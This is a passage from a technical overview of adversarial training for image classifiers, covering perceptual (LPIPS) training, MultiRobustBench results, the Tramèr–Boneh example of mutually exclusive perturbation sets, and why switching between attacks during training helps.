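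These figures are averages over attacks, not union accuracies, which count only the images a network classifies correctly under every attack. On the two CIFAR collections, L1, L2 and L∞ together have half the weight in the average and the other 18 attacks have the other half, so a network could score 50% even if it classified almost no image correctly under all 21. The networks were also trained on every attack in the test, so the table does not show how accurate they would be against a new one.

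### One broad set for unknown attacks

Perceptual adversarial training tries to prepare for unknown attacks without listing them. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, who proposed it, reasoned that most attacks produce an image that looks much like the original, whatever the method. Training on every similar-looking image should then cover most attacks at once. In place of a norm on pixel values, the perturbation set uses a distance called LPIPS:

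$$S(x) = \{\,x' : \|\phi(x')-\phi(x)\|_2 \le \varepsilon\,\}$$

Here φ(x) is a vector of a neural network's internal activations on the image x, rescaled so that no layer dominates. These activations respond to edges and textures, and distances between the vectors match people's judgements of similarity better than pixel distances do. Slightly warping an image can change many pixels a lot while leaving φ almost the same.

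The search is harder than with pixel norms because there is no simple formula for projecting onto this set. The quality of the distance also depends on the network used to compute it. *Position* describes work that found weaknesses in LPIPS and replaced it with a more robust version for adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues pointed out that a perfect distance measure of any kind would already solve the classification problem.

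Wang, Wei and colleagues compared published results on MultiRobustBench, a CIFAR-10 benchmark whose score measures how close a model comes to the best known defence across many attacks. A ResNet-50 with perceptual adversarial training scores 58.5 and has 71.6% clean accuracy. A smaller network with E-AT scores 52.2 and has 82.4% clean accuracy, and its training took about a seventy-sixth of the computation. The broad set used in perceptual training therefore protects against more kinds of attack, but with lower clean accuracy and much more computation. A ResNet-50 trained with CAS scored almost as high, 57.2, with about a fifth of the computation. Unlike perceptual training, however, CAS needs a list of attacks in advance.

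*Position* suggests another approach, in which a generative model would learn to produce realistic changes for use in training. It also notes that there is little theory on when robustness should extend to unforeseen attacks, so this can still be determined only by experiment.

### Whether some sets conflict

In some problems, no classifier can withstand two perturbation sets at once, even though each alone is easy to withstand. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) called such sets mutually exclusive perturbations.

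Suppose the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one large value equal to y and 10,000 small values, each equal to 0.01y. One attacker has an L∞ budget of 0.02, which is enough to reverse the sign of every small value but hardly changes the large one, so a classifier that uses only the sign of the large value is always right against this attacker. Another attacker has an L1 budget of 2, which is enough to reverse the sign of the large value but can change the sum of the small values, 100y, by at most 2. A classifier that uses only the sign of that sum is therefore always right against the second attacker.

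If the attacker can choose either budget, an input with a large value of +1 and small values of −0.01 could be a positive example after the L∞ attack or a negative example after the L1 attack. Any classifier must give both the same label, so it gets one of them wrong. The same holds for the opposite input, with −1 and +0.01. Union accuracy therefore can't exceed 50%, the same as always guessing "positive".

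The conflict disappears if the inputs also contain a feature that neither attacker can reverse. People recognise most objects after a slight rotation or a faint change to every pixel, so photographs must contain many such features. The theory proves that conflicts can exist, but not that they cause the trade-offs measured on photographs. These trade-offs may instead come from networks that are too small, too little data or poor training.

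Wang, Wei and colleagues give a reason to suspect the training. Consider a network that has trained on one attack and now trains on another, which changes its weights by Δθ. To a second-order approximation, the average loss over the two attacks still falls if

$$\|\Delta\theta\| \;<\; \frac{2\,\|\nabla R_{\text{avg}}\|\cos\psi}{\lambda_{\max}}$$

where R_avg is the average loss, ψ is the angle between its gradient and the gradient for the new attack, and λ_max is the largest curvature of R_avg. With a gradient of length 1, an angle of 60 degrees and a curvature of 10, the limit is 0.1. A long stretch of training on one attack can easily go past the limit and undo earlier gains. Switching attacks at every step keeps each stretch short. This fits their results, since three epochs on one attack at a time did more harm than good overall, while methods that switched constantly raised average robustness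 by about 18 points on CIFAR-10.

There is less evidence that scale helps. In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026), more training examples lowered the error under L1, L2 and L∞ attacks, but the tests were small and used MNIST and CIFAR-10. Zhang and Wang's extra experts raised union accuracy only up to five layers. In the ImageNet-UA experiments, training on a billion ordinary photographs raised the score on unforeseen attacks by less than six points, though that network had no adversarial training.

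Better sampling has not removed the trade-off either. As Wang, Wei and colleagues added more image effects to CAS, average robustness across all the attacks rose steadily, but robustness to L1, L2 and L∞ perturbations fell slightly.
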